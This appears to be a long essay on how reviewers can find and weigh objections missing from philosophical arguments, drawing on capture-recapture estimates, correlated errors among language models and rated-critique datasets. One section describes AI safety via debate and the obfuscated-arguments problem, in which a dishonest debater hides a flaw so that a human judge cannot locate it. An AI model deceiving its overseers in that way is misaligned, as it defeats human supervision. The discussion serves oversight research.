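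Software engineers have seen this in practice. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, observed that inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions, which leads to underestimates of the remaining faults. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, concluded that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimation was substantial. Wohlin and colleagues proposed a correction based on experience. Engineers can learn how large a correction to make because missed faults often show up later when the software fails, but a philosopher who misses a consideration may never find out.

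The formula can also overestimate the total. If Maya is an economist and Tom is a scholar of Buddhism, each may list points that would rarely occur to the other, so their lists will overlap unusually little and the estimate will be too high. The people who find the most considerations between them may therefore also produce the worst estimate. A reviewer should still prefer them, since finding a consideration is more useful than estimating how many are missing.

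A high estimate of how many considerations are missing is a good reason to collect more lists, but a low one is reassuring only if there is separate evidence that the generators don't share blind spots.

### Whether different language models are independent

Models are the easiest source of considerations, and a reviewer could ask ten of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models fail independently by comparing the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. However, random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options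 are more tempting than others and would attract people too.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examines forecasts of 568 events by three models from different companies. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Between human forecasters, it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 on rough numerical estimates, but this falls to between 0.60 and 0.69 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. *Hidden Clones* (2026) calculates that 17 models that answer questions about images are statistically equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

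These results weigh against taking a vote among models, but a reviewer collecting considerations needs only one model to produce each point. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, though with 15 attempts at each multiple-choice question, some of those successes will be lucky guesses. A reviewer who kept every answer would still have had the right one in her list almost every time, but she would have needed a way to recognise it.

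Omissions depend on how often every generator fails at once. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that this rate can't be calculated from the correlations between pairs of models. Two groups of models can have the same accuracy and pairwise correlations but differ in how often all their models are wrong together. He tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail on about 2% of the problems, but they all failed on 5.2%. That is only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong, but the proof doesn't depend on those problems. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between lists to estimate what is missing from all of them, so it can fail for the same reason.

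Evidence from open-ended tasks is closer to what a reviewer needs than evidence about wrong answers, because the reviewer is looking for things left off a list. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended requests and measured how similar the responses were by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. The average similarity between responses from different models was 71% to 82%. In their best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and most compared time to a river.

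Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that this measure exaggerates the effect. Jiang and colleagues had compared their figures with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is close to zero. But two answers to the same request resemble each other even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Such pairs had a typical similarity of 70% to 72%. Schaeffer and colleagues still found some convergence after allowing for this. Pairs of responses to the same request were highly similar two to three times as often as pairs that expressed different ideas. Their own sample of 750 metaphors also included 604 with a river.

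Neither team had a usable set of human answers to compare with the models' answers, and describing time as a river is an ancient human cliché. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) does compare models with people, and finds that people's ideas were more varied than models' in all five datasets it examines. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), 98.8% of the ideas in the human pool were distinct, compared with 47.8% of those from GPT-4o with ordinary instructions.

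### Combining people, models and books

In *Argument Collapse*, the closest test of independent generation, Kim and colleagues asked five models to answer 195 questions on which the *New York Times* had published short essays by several invited writers. When the models were given no special instructions, 3.4% of their main arguments were unique within a debate, compared with 65.3% of the human writers'. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop trying to be perfectly sterile.

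The researchers then asked each model for as many essays as there were human writers, and told it to vary the arguments as widely as possible. Each model now covered 50% to 55% of the distinct human arguments. Together, the five models covered 73.9%, including 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. In the cleanliness debate, only one of the five models made the point that societies have different ideas of what hygiene is.

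Kim and colleagues present this as a failure of the models, but it looks better from a reviewer's position. The five models found two thirds of the arguments that only one human writer in a debate had made, all of which the other human writers had missed. However, the models wrote about five times as many essays as the people, and the newspaper may have chosen writers who would disagree. Between 40% and 52% of each model's arguments also matched nothing that the human writers had said. Nobody judged the quality of these arguments, so some may be worthless, but a reviewer would want to look at them.

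Zhu and Lazar likewise found that people and models each raised considerations the other missed. People more often listed particular consequences, such as effects on someone's career or on an institution, while models more often listed deception, dignity and shame. A panel of people and models should therefore find more than either alone, and the people are especially useful for points that depend on knowing a subject well.

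Instructions can make models' ideas somewhat more varied. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, the most varied model ideas came from giving the model different personas and asking it to reason in steps. By one measure, these ideas were more varied than the human ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also increased the measured variety of metaphors by rewording their request. The share of responses with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. Different wording may spread the answers more evenly over the same ideas without adding many new ones.

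The case for mixing philosophical traditions rests on history rather than experiments. A Buddhist philosopher and an economist start from different examples and worry about different mistakes, so they probably don't overlook all the same things. Telling a model to answer as a Buddhist philosopher is a weaker way to find omissions, because every persona comes from the same training.

A literature search can find considerations that don't occur to anyone reviewing the argument, such as an objection in an old journal that no living specialist remembers. It can also miss work in other languages or under unfamiliar terms. Someone who searched for "experience machine" today would find De Brigard's question about leaving it, but might miss a discussion of the same issue under "virtual reality". The searcher should therefore start from the neutral question, as the other generators do.

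### Judging which considerations matter

A reviewer with ten generators may end up with a hundred items. If the author answered them all, the paper would be very long, and readers could easily overlook the one reply that fails. A flat list also gives each item one line, however much it matters. In Maya and Tom's table, the preference for the life one already has could seriously weaken step 3, while the point about animals probably makes little difference.

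Many items on the models' lists may not be considerations. About 45% of the criteria that Zhu and Lazar counted as unique to those lists fell under practical wisdom or framing, including reminders to connect the reasoning to the conclusion and to present the dilemma in a balanced way. These reminders are sensible advice for writing an analysis, but they aren't reasons for or against any action. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that people may dispute whether such items are moral considerations.

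The reviewer therefore needs to judge relevance before she sends the list to the author. For each item, she can suppose that it is true and ask how much a careful reader's confidence in the conclusion would change. She can then drop items that would make no difference and group those that affect the same step. This rough sort doesn't determine how much weight each objection deserves, but it keeps trivial points from hiding serious ones.

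The number of generators that listed an item mainly measures how easily the point comes to mind, so it is a poor basis for ranking. The author has probably already considered the points that many generators listed, and the one she needs to hear may appear on only one list.

Using a model to sort the considerations creates a similar problem. Kim and colleagues tested six automated evaluators on essays from the newspaper debates. All six tended to prefer essays whose main argument also appeared in other essays over essays whose main argument was unique. With human essays, they favoured the common argument in 59% to 75% of debates. A reviewer who lets such an evaluator shorten her list therefore risks losing the rare considerations she collected many lists to find, although common arguments may sometimes be common because they are good. She should at least read the items it rejects.

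### Considerations that have occurred to nobody

Edmund Gettier's three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) gives the standard example of an objection that a whole field seemed to have overlooked. Gettier argued against the view that someone knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they have good reason to. In one of his cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job and, without realising it, has ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and he has good reason for it, but most philosophers agree that he doesn't know it.

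Suppose a reviewer in 1962 had asked a dozen English-speaking philosophers to list every consideration relevant to this view of knowledge. They might have mentioned lucky guesses, scepticism about the senses, and how much evidence a person needs. If their lists overlapped heavily, a capture-recapture estimate of the number of missing considerations would have been close to zero. The philosophers could have worked in different cities, never met, and passed every other test of independence the reviewer knew how to apply.

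Yet similar cases already existed. In 1948 Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. Russell was making the simpler point that a true belief need not be knowledge, and he didn't use the case to object to the view Gettier attacked. The eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara imagined a desert traveller who walks towards a mirage expecting water and finds real water there under a rock. A scholar of Indian philosophy might have put this on the list in 1962. Some historians also doubt that Gettier's target was as widely accepted before 1963 as textbooks suggest. If they're right, fewer people had a reason to look for counterexamples. So Gettier's example partly shows the value of asking a wider group, but it doesn't show that a wider group would always be enough.

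In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher of science P. Kyle Stanford argued that there are probably serious alternatives to today's theories that scientists haven't thought of. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than any alternative they can think of. Stanford argued that this is risky because past scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted the evidence of the time equally well and that later scientists accepted. One of his examples is Charles Darwin, who explained heredity by particles that travel from all over the body to the reproductive organs. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material.

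Michael Devitt replied in 2011 that scientific methods have improved, so the failures of nineteenth-century biologists are weak evidence about their successors. Stanford has countered that modern peer review and large research grants discourage scientists from exploring radical alternatives. They have not settled how often scientists now overlook something important, but both treat it as depending on how a community searches and what it rewards.

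In *The Problem of Unconceived Objections* (2014), Moti Mizrahi applied the argument to philosophy. Philosophers have often defended a position without thinking of a serious objection that someone raised later, so today's philosophers are probably doing the same. Devitt's reply is harder to use here, because it isn't clear that philosophers have become much better at thinking of objections. However, a serious objection may turn out to have a good answer or require only a small change to the position, so a history of late objections doesn't show that the positions were refuted. Mizrahi's argument is itself philosophical, so by its own reasoning there are probably serious objections to it that nobody has raised. It seems fairer to conclude that philosophers should keep their conclusions but be less confident in them than the known objections suggest, especially when the arguments are recent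 and few people have examined them.

In 1980, a reviewer might have collected lists of considerations about the experience machine that agreed almost completely but all left out the case of people already in the machine, which Kolber did not raise until 1994. She could not have estimated the chance of such an omission from the overlap between the lists, but recording the date, her question and who answered it would have let later reviewers know which kinds of people to ask next.

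## Who should choose the objections an argument answers?

Independent lists can leave an author with dozens of considerations, and she can't answer all of them at length. If she chooses which to answer, she has a reason to prefer the ones she can answer well. A text that replies to eight objections also looks more careful than one that replies to two, regardless of which objections they are. Step-by-step review doesn't correct this, because the reviewer judges whether each reply succeeds, and replies to weak objections usually succeed.

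An author can choose objections badly without being dishonest. The psychologist Deanna Kuhn interviewed 160 people aged 14 to 70 about why pupils fail at school, why released prisoners reoffend and what causes unemployment. The philosopher Govier (1997) reports in *Arguing Forever?* that half of them could not state an objection to their own view, and between 30% and 40% could not describe a different view. One participant said, "I seem to have covered everything." Graduate students in philosophy did extremely well, so trained authors can probably think of objections, but that doesn't mean they will answer the damaging ones.

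### Straw men and weak men

A straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's argument that an author refutes as if it were the real one. Suppose a hedonist suggests that people refuse Nozick's machine because they prefer the life they already have. An author who replies that people wouldn't turn down paradise out of laziness has changed a claim about attachment into one about laziness. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the reply with what the hedonist wrote.

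In *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), Talisse and Aikin described a form of the straw man that is harder to catch. As *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) summarises their point, an author can also misrepresent the state of a whole debate by choosing a relatively weak opponent to criticise. Philosophers now call this the weak man. The opponent is real and the author may report the opponent's argument fairly, but readers infer that the other side had nothing better.

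For example, a blogger defends the experience-only view by claiming that people refuse Nozick's machine only because they dislike the idea of electrodes. The author quotes the blogger in full and replies that some people with Parkinson's disease accept electrodes, and that Nozick's story would work as well with a wireless machine. She then concludes that defenders of the experience-only view can't explain the refusals. A reviewer who checks the quotation and the reply will find no errors in them. The mistake is in her conclusion, and noticing it requires knowing that other defenders have better explanations.

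*Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) says that a weak man can rest on "scrupulously accurate" depictions of an argument. It also describes the hollow man, which represents nobody's actual view. An author who begins "some people would say" may have made one. According to a remark quoted in The Non Sequitur's *The weak man*, the tactic relies on an audience that doesn't know the other side's best arguments. The same post recommends that readers ask what other arguments there are whenever an author rejects a claim by refuting one argument for it.

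Answering a poor argument is sometimes acceptable. A lecturer with one hour to cover hedonism may have time for only one of its defenders, and a popular mistake can be worth correcting. If the author tells readers that stronger defences exist, or claims only to have refuted the blogger, she hasn't misled anyone.

### The duty to reply

The philosopher Ralph Johnson has argued since the 1980s that authors owe their readers replies to objections. People use arguments to persuade others by reason, and they need to do this only where someone disagrees or might doubt the conclusion. A reader whose objection goes unanswered hasn't been rationally persuaded. Johnson therefore holds that an argument in the full sense has both a core of premises and conclusion and a "dialectical tier" in which the author answers objections and deals with rival positions.

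In *The Dialectical Tier Revisited* (2002), Johnson illustrates this with John Stuart Mill's defence of free expression. Mill argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes their own infallibility. He then imagined a critic who says that a government assumes no more infallibility when it forbids the spread of error than when it does anything else on its own judgment. Mill answered that a government assumes much more when it forbids the spread of error. Johnson finds three ways Mill could have gone wrong here: he could have misstated the objection, replied to it badly, or failed to deal with another objection he should have answered.

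A reviewer can read the critic to check whether an objection is misstated, and can judge a reply like any other argument. But to detect an unanswered objection, she needs to know which objections the author should have answered, and Johnson admits that this is "uncharted territory".

Govier welcomes Johnson's idea but doubts that anyone could meet the duty as he first stated it. An author might spend years answering every objection and rival view, and someone could publish a new objection the next day. She distinguishes an exhaustive case, which answers everything raised before a given date, from a good case, which answers only what is significant. An objection may be significant because it is logically serious, meaning that the position or the argument for it would fail if the objection were right. It may also be significant because the audience takes it seriously, even if the author thinks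 it silly. Govier doesn't claim to have solved the problem of choosing which objections to answer.

Her two marks of significance can conflict. If an audience worries mostly that floating in a tank for decades would be unhealthy, the author has to discuss the tank, and may satisfy that audience completely without mentioning that people might refuse because they are attached to their present lives.

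Johnson later suggested that authors could treat objections as opportunities and choose among them partly by interest, though he did not know how to reconcile this with a duty to reply. Interest is a reasonable way to choose a research topic, but choosing objections this way serves readers poorly when they are deciding what to believe, because an author can easily lose interest in the objection she can't answer.

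Govier also asked where the duty ends. A reply to an objection is itself an argument, so critics can object to it, and the author would then owe them another reply. In a later work that Johnson quotes, she called this "a staircase that mounts forever". Johnson answered that his claim concerns only the paradigm case of argument and that some arguments don't need the second tier. He also pointed out that people don't demand that every premise be supported by another, and thought that whatever stops that regress would stop this one. But he acknowledged an objection from Hans Hansen, who asked how limiting the duty to certain cases would prevent a regress in those cases.

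Aikin defends the duty to reply to objections by arguing that an argument can't justify its hearers in accepting its conclusion unless it deals with defeaters, the considerations that remove or weaken its support. This suggests that an objection too slight to change a careful reader's confidence would not create a duty to reply. To use that rule, a reviewer needs some way to measure how much an objection matters.

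### Rating objections instead of conclusions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) provides such a measure. It concerns questions that have no accessible correct answer and no agreed method for finding one, but on which people can make progress by considering arguments. Raters read a short text that takes a position, then a critique of it, and judge how much damage the critique does. Cooper and colleagues think this is easier than deciding, for example, whether utilitarianism is true, because people on both sides of a philosophical dispute often agree that a particular argument is important, even when they never agree about the answer.

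The dataset contains 951 rated critiques of 442 positions in AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and other subjects. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated almost all 951, and five other people rated some. Each rating uses seven scales from 0 to 1.

| Scale | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false |
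| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique asserts is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can tell what the critique means |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing to its case |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one issue |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

One position is that a moral conclusion can be derived from facts alone, as in this argument: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Another critique is that the "ought" is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks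 they ought to do. Three raters gave both critiques 1.00 for centrality, since each attacks something the argument needs. For strength, they gave the correct critique 1.00 and the mistaken one between 0 and 0.10, while Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken one 0.9.

The weight of an objection is its centrality multiplied by its strength. Under the rubric, a weight of 0.25 means that the objection refutes a quarter of the position. A reader fully convinced of a simple claim would drop to 75% confidence. If the position is an argument, the objection removes a quarter of the change in confidence that the argument would otherwise produce.

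Cooper and colleagues use only the product of centrality and strength when they compare raters or score models, because people often disagree about how to divide it between the two. Suppose a critic says that a voting system is bad because it fails an extremely important test, but the test is actually unimportant. One rater may think the critic is attacking the central claim that the system passes every important test. The critic hardly weakens that claim, so this rater gives 0.9 for centrality and 0.1 for strength. Another may think the target is the minor claim that the system passes this particular test. The critic has refuted that claim, so this rater gives 0.1 for centrality and 0.9 for strength. Multiplying the scores gives a weight of 0.09 in both cases.

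### How far raters agree

To see how subjective the ratings are, four people rated the same 52 critiques without seeing one another's scores, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. They were instructed to change a rating only for a reason about the critique, not merely because others disagreed.

Cooper and colleagues measured how far each person's ratings were from the group's final average, combining the scales. Each person's average distance was between 0.08 and 0.13 before the discussion and between 0.06 and 0.07 afterwards. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.17 away. The comparison slightly favours the people, since their own ratings form part of the average. The raters also worked closely together, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

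Most large disagreements shrank until no two raters were more than 0.3 apart, which is still a wide gap for ranking objections. Three disagreements remained larger, and one of them is especially relevant to omissions. The position text proposes that the state make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The critique objects that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, which the text doesn't mention. All four raters gave this objection 1.00 for centrality, but their strength scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.70.

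They disagreed about how far the objection was "priced in", meaning so obvious that anyone who proposed the policy must already have taken it into account. Raters give less credit for such objections. That is fair if the author has weighed the objection, but an author could leave out an obvious and serious objection and benefit from readers who assume she has thought about it.

Raters also read positions fairly literally. If a text claims only that one voting system resists tactical voting better than another, a critique that the system elects more extreme candidates gets 0 for centrality. This is the right score for that text, but it means an author can reduce a serious objection's centrality score to 0 by asking a narrower question.

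### How well models rate objections

Cooper and colleagues also tested whether models could rank critiques of the same position as Emery Cooper had. Their error measure penalizes reversing two critiques more if she rated them very differently. Random guessing scored 0.173, GPT-4o 0.146, Claude Opus 4.1 0.090 and GPT-5 0.080. Letting a model reason before answering sometimes lowered the error and sometimes raised it, generally by a small amount.

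These results may overstate how well the models judge critiques. Most of the model-written critiques were weak, and almost all the long ones written by the researchers were strong, so a model could do fairly well by recognising the style. Such a model might be less reliable on objections from a mixed group of people.

Newer models are better. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) expanded the dataset to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. Epoch AI explains that the new score is 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings. Experts don't agree perfectly, so even an ideal model would score only about 85. This score makes up 60% of an index that also tests logical consistency and decision theory. On 10 August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6, when the highest achievable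 score was about 91. On the rated critiques alone, the best models were also well below the ceiling of about 85, though Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach it in about a year.

A model that rated every critique perfectly would still need someone to supply the critiques. The ratings don't test whether a model can detect that the most damaging objection is missing from the set. Cooper and colleagues have a test of how well models write objections, but the index does not yet include it. One model writes a new critique of a position, and a second model rates it after seeing the existing critiques and their scores. This test could identify models that write strong objections, but a model could get a high score for one strong objection while omitting a stronger one.

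### Coverage by weight

Suppose a reviewer has collected eight objections to the experience machine argument, and several raters have agreed on these illustrative scores:

| Objection | Centrality | Strength | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People may refuse because they prefer the life they already have | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| What people value is poor evidence of what benefits them | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
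| Six minor objections, each | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

The minor objections include complaints that nobody could build the machine, that "most people" is vague and that step 5 should contain the word "probably". The author answers all six minor objections well and ignores the two serious ones. She has covered 75% of the objections by count but only 22% by weight, because those six account for 0.36 of the total weight of 1.64. If she had answered only the two serious objections, she would have covered 25% by count and 78% by weight.

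The total exceeds 1 because the weights aren't shares of a whole. An unanswered objection with weight w leaves 1 − w of the argument's force, and if the objections are independent, these fractions multiply. The author answered the six minor objections but not the two serious ones, so the argument keeps 0.28 × 0.44, or 12%, of its force. Answering only the two serious ones would have left 0.94⁶, or 69%. Each of the author's six replies would still have passed step review.

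Coverage is harder to inflate when it is measured by the weight of the objections answered instead of their number. An author can raise the count by splitting one minor objection into three and answering each part, but the parts together shouldn't weigh much more than the original objection. She could still inflate the figure by choosing the weights, so somebody else has to assign them. An objection should also count as answered only if the reply works.

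The coverage figure is rough even when the raters are impartial. If one rater gave the first objection 0.13 instead of 0.72, coverage from answering the six minor objections would rise from 22% to 34%. That is still low because the second serious objection is unanswered, so in this case the verdict is the same with either rating. The calculation also omits any objection missing from the list, so a reviewer who had collected only the six minor objections would have reported 100% coverage.

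Weights also help with Govier's staircase. A critic's response to a reply can restore no more than the weight the original objection had before the reply. Suppose an objection has weight 0.72, the author answers it, and a critic's response restores half of its force. The objection now weighs 0.36. If the next two exchanges go the same way, its weight falls to 0.18 and then 0.09. A reviewer who ignores anything below 0.10 could stop there. If the critic's response is decisive and restores the full 0.72, the author should change the argument instead of writing another reply. The reviewer should also check the combined effect of the ignored objections, since six at 0.06 remove almost a third of the argument's force.

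### Letting an opponent choose

An opponent who wants the argument to fail has a reason to look for the objection that does the most damage. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using this incentive to supervise AI systems. Two models give competing answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which model gave the more useful and truthful information, and that model wins while the other loses.

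"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which someone asks where to go on holiday, and one model proposes Alaska while the other proposes Bali. The model arguing for Alaska points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and its rival answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveller may not have thought about passports, but she hears about both the problem and the solution because each helped one debater's case.

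The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied this kind of incentive in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). In their model, an interested party can withhold information but can't lie, because the recipient can verify whatever it discloses. They asked when someone who relies on such parties will make the same decision she would have made with all the information.

Competition isn't always necessary for full disclosure. If a buyer assumes the worst about anything a seller doesn't disclose, a seller who knows a product is excellent will prove it. A seller with a good product must then prove its quality too, or the buyer will take silence to mean that the product is bad. The same reasoning applies down to the worst product. However, this requires the buyer to know what the seller could have disclosed, and a reader of a philosophical argument usually doesn't know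 what a well-informed author could have mentioned.

Competition between an author and an opponent demands less of the reader. Take the earlier example of ten independent considerations, four of which double the odds of a conclusion and six of which halve them. A reader who knows all ten gives the conclusion a probability of 20%. The author wants the reader's confidence to be as high as possible, and the opponent wants it to be as low as possible. If the author reports only the four favourable considerations, the reader is at 94%. Whenever the reader is above 20%, at least one unfavourable consideration is missing and the opponent has a reason to supply it, just as the author has a reason to supply a favourable one whenever the reader is below 20%. The reader can therefore take everything at face value, without knowing how many considerations exist, and still end at 20%.

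This works in general only if, whenever the reader is about to decide differently than she would with all the information, some party prefers the better-informed decision. That party must also know what is missing and be able to show it to her. Philosophical debates can fail each of these conditions.

### Points that neither side raises

Two debaters can't disclose a consideration that neither has thought of. If both are unaware of two of the six unfavourable considerations, the reader hears four on each side and settles at 50%. Two copies of one language model make especially poor opponents, because models tend to overlook the same things.

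Opposing debaters may also accept the same framing of the question. If the question is whether anything besides experience matters to well-being, one debater defends "yes" and the other "no". Neither gains by suggesting that "well-being" covers two things, such as how happy someone is and how successful their life has been, and that the answer differs between them. The reviewer could give this position to a third debater, but only if she thinks of it or has already tried rephrasing the question.

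Sometimes both sides know about a consideration and neither wants to mention it. Suppose the opponent of Nozick's argument is a hedonist who holds that pleasure is good for people because everyone values it for its own sake. The objection with weight 0.56, that what people value is poor evidence of what benefits them, would damage her own argument in the same way as step 4 of Nozick's. So she will probably attack step 3 instead, by arguing that people refuse the machine because they prefer the life they have. The judge then hears only one serious objection and leaves the argument with 28% of its force, rather than the 12% it would have kept if the judge had heard both.

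The reviewer needs someone who gains by raising the missing objection. She could appoint a critic with no position to defend and reward them for finding serious problems with either side. She could also recruit several opponents who reject the conclusion for different reasons. For example, a critic who thinks well-being consists in developing human abilities, whatever people want, would want to attack step 4.

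An opponent also has a reason to choose the objection that will most impress the judge, which may not be the strongest. If a vivid story about electrodes would move the judge more than a point about evidence, a debater who wants to win will tell the story. The author can reply that the story is irrelevant, but the judge has to recognise that the reply is right. Independent ratings can help. The opponents propose objections, people who don't know which side proposed them rate how serious they are, and the author has to answer the most serious first.

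### When the judge cannot weigh the exchange

Debate can also fail when an argument has a mistake that nobody can locate. Beth Barnes described this in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), after she and Paul Christiano had studied debates between people. A dishonest debater argues for a false conclusion in many plausible steps. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but can't tell which. The judge has to choose between a detailed argument and the claim that it contains a mistake somewhere. Always siding with the objector wouldn't help, because a dishonest debater could make the same claim about a sound argument.

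Cooper and colleagues think this problem is at least as relevant to philosophy as to other subjects, and they included the clarity scale partly because of it. Clarity helps when a debater hides behind vague language, but an argument can be clear in every line and still contain a mistake that nobody can find. Many philosophers have rejected an argument for scepticism or for the existence of God without being sure which premise to deny.

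Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a way around this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each of them a probability. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and argues that its probability should be higher or lower, and the process repeats on that claim. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, so it doesn't need to find the bad step.

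Suppose the prover offers ten independent steps, and the estimator assigns about an even chance that at least one is wrong but cannot identify which. It can give each step a 93% chance of being right, which makes the chance that all ten are right about 48%. The judge then learns that the argument is doubtful even though nobody has found a mistake in it.

The proposal has a mathematical guarantee that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. But the guarantee holds only if small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the probability of the main claim. This matters for the ten steps because people can rarely tell a 93% philosophical premise from a 97% one, and using 97% instead of 93% for each step raises the chance that all ten are right from 48% to 74%. The procedure is also designed for errors in the claims the prover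 has listed, so an estimator who rates them all correctly may still not know about a consideration the prover left out.

Experiments give some support to the idea that opponents bring out missing evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read. Two models that could read the story argued for different answers and quoted passages, which the system verified. The judges, whether humans or weaker models, were more accurate after a debate than after hearing one model argue for an assigned answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that weaker models were also more accurate after a debate than when answering alone, if the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

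Those experiments come close to Milgrom and Roberts's conditions. The debaters had opposite aims, both had the full text of the story, and the judge could trust the quotations. The questions also had known answers. But a debate about Nozick has no complete text for either side to quote from, and the judge has to decide how much each point matters as well as whether it is true.

A researcher could test debate by planting omissions in philosophical arguments and comparing how many of them opponents find with how many ordinary reviewers find. The researcher would need to watch closely for false alarms, because an opponent rewarded for successful attacks will accuse almost any text of leaving something out.

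## When does hedging make a conclusion impossible to refute?

An author who can't answer an objection can weaken her conclusion until the objection no longer applies. Suppose a critic of the experience machine argument shows that many people refuse to enter the machine only because they are attached to their present lives. If the author has concluded only that something besides experience *may* matter, she can accept the point and keep her conclusion. A reviewer checking each step will tend to approve the weaker wording, and is often right to, because many first drafts claim too much. But an honest correction and an evasion can look alike.

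### What a qualification can do

Some qualifications express uncertainty. If the author adds "probably" to step 5, she is still claiming that something besides experience probably matters, and someone who is nearly sure that nothing else does still disagrees with her.

Authors also use qualifications to narrow a claim to what they have shown. "Most of the first-year students Weijers surveyed would refuse" covers far fewer people than "most people would refuse", but it can still be refuted. It would have been false if 40 of his 79 students had chosen the machine.

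Qualifications can also make a claim impossible to refute, as in "some people would in some sense be reluctant to enter". If a thousand people enter gladly, the author can say that others would hesitate, or that the thousand were reluctant in a sense they didn't notice.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, describe this loss of content by treating a claim as a limit on how the world might be. The vaguer the claim, the more possibilities it leaves open, and a refusal to answer leaves them all open. They trained a language model to make claims less specific when a user demands more certainty. Given "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994", the model kept the date when a guess was good enough. Asked to be somewhat confident, it wrote that he was born in 1994, which rules out every other year. When asked to be confident, it wrote that he was born "on a day that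 is not a typical or common birthdate", which rules out almost nothing.

Answers to two sets of factual questions became more accurate as they became less specific. The researchers had instructed their automated grader not to penalise an answer for being vaguer than the correct one. That was reasonable for an experiment on trading detail for accuracy, but a step reviewer who asks only whether each sentence of a philosophical argument is acceptable also leaves vagueness unpenalised.

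### Flew's gardener

In *Theology and Falsification* (1950), Antony Flew described how a claim can gradually lose its content, a process he called "the death by a thousand qualifications". Two explorers find flowers and weeds growing in a jungle clearing, and one of them says that a gardener must tend it. They keep watch and see nobody, so he suggests that the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but the fence never moves and the dogs never bark. He then says that the gardener can't be seen, touched, smelt or heard. The other explorer asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

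Flew starts from the premise that to assert something is to deny its opposite, so whatever would count against an assertion is part of what the speaker denies. If nothing would count against it, the speaker denies nothing and therefore asserts nothing. Flew applied this argument to religious belief. A believer says that God loves us as a father loves his children, then sees a child dying of throat cancer while God does nothing obvious to help. The believer adds that God's love is "not a merely human love". Flew asked what would have to happen before the believer would admit that God does not love us.

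Antony Flew didn't object to every qualification. The invisible man in H. G. Wells's novel can't be seen, but people can touch and smell him, and he is otherwise an ordinary man. The number of qualifications is therefore a poor guide to whether an author has hedged too much, because a conclusion with five of them can still be definite and a single "in some sense" can leave even a short conclusion with no definite content.

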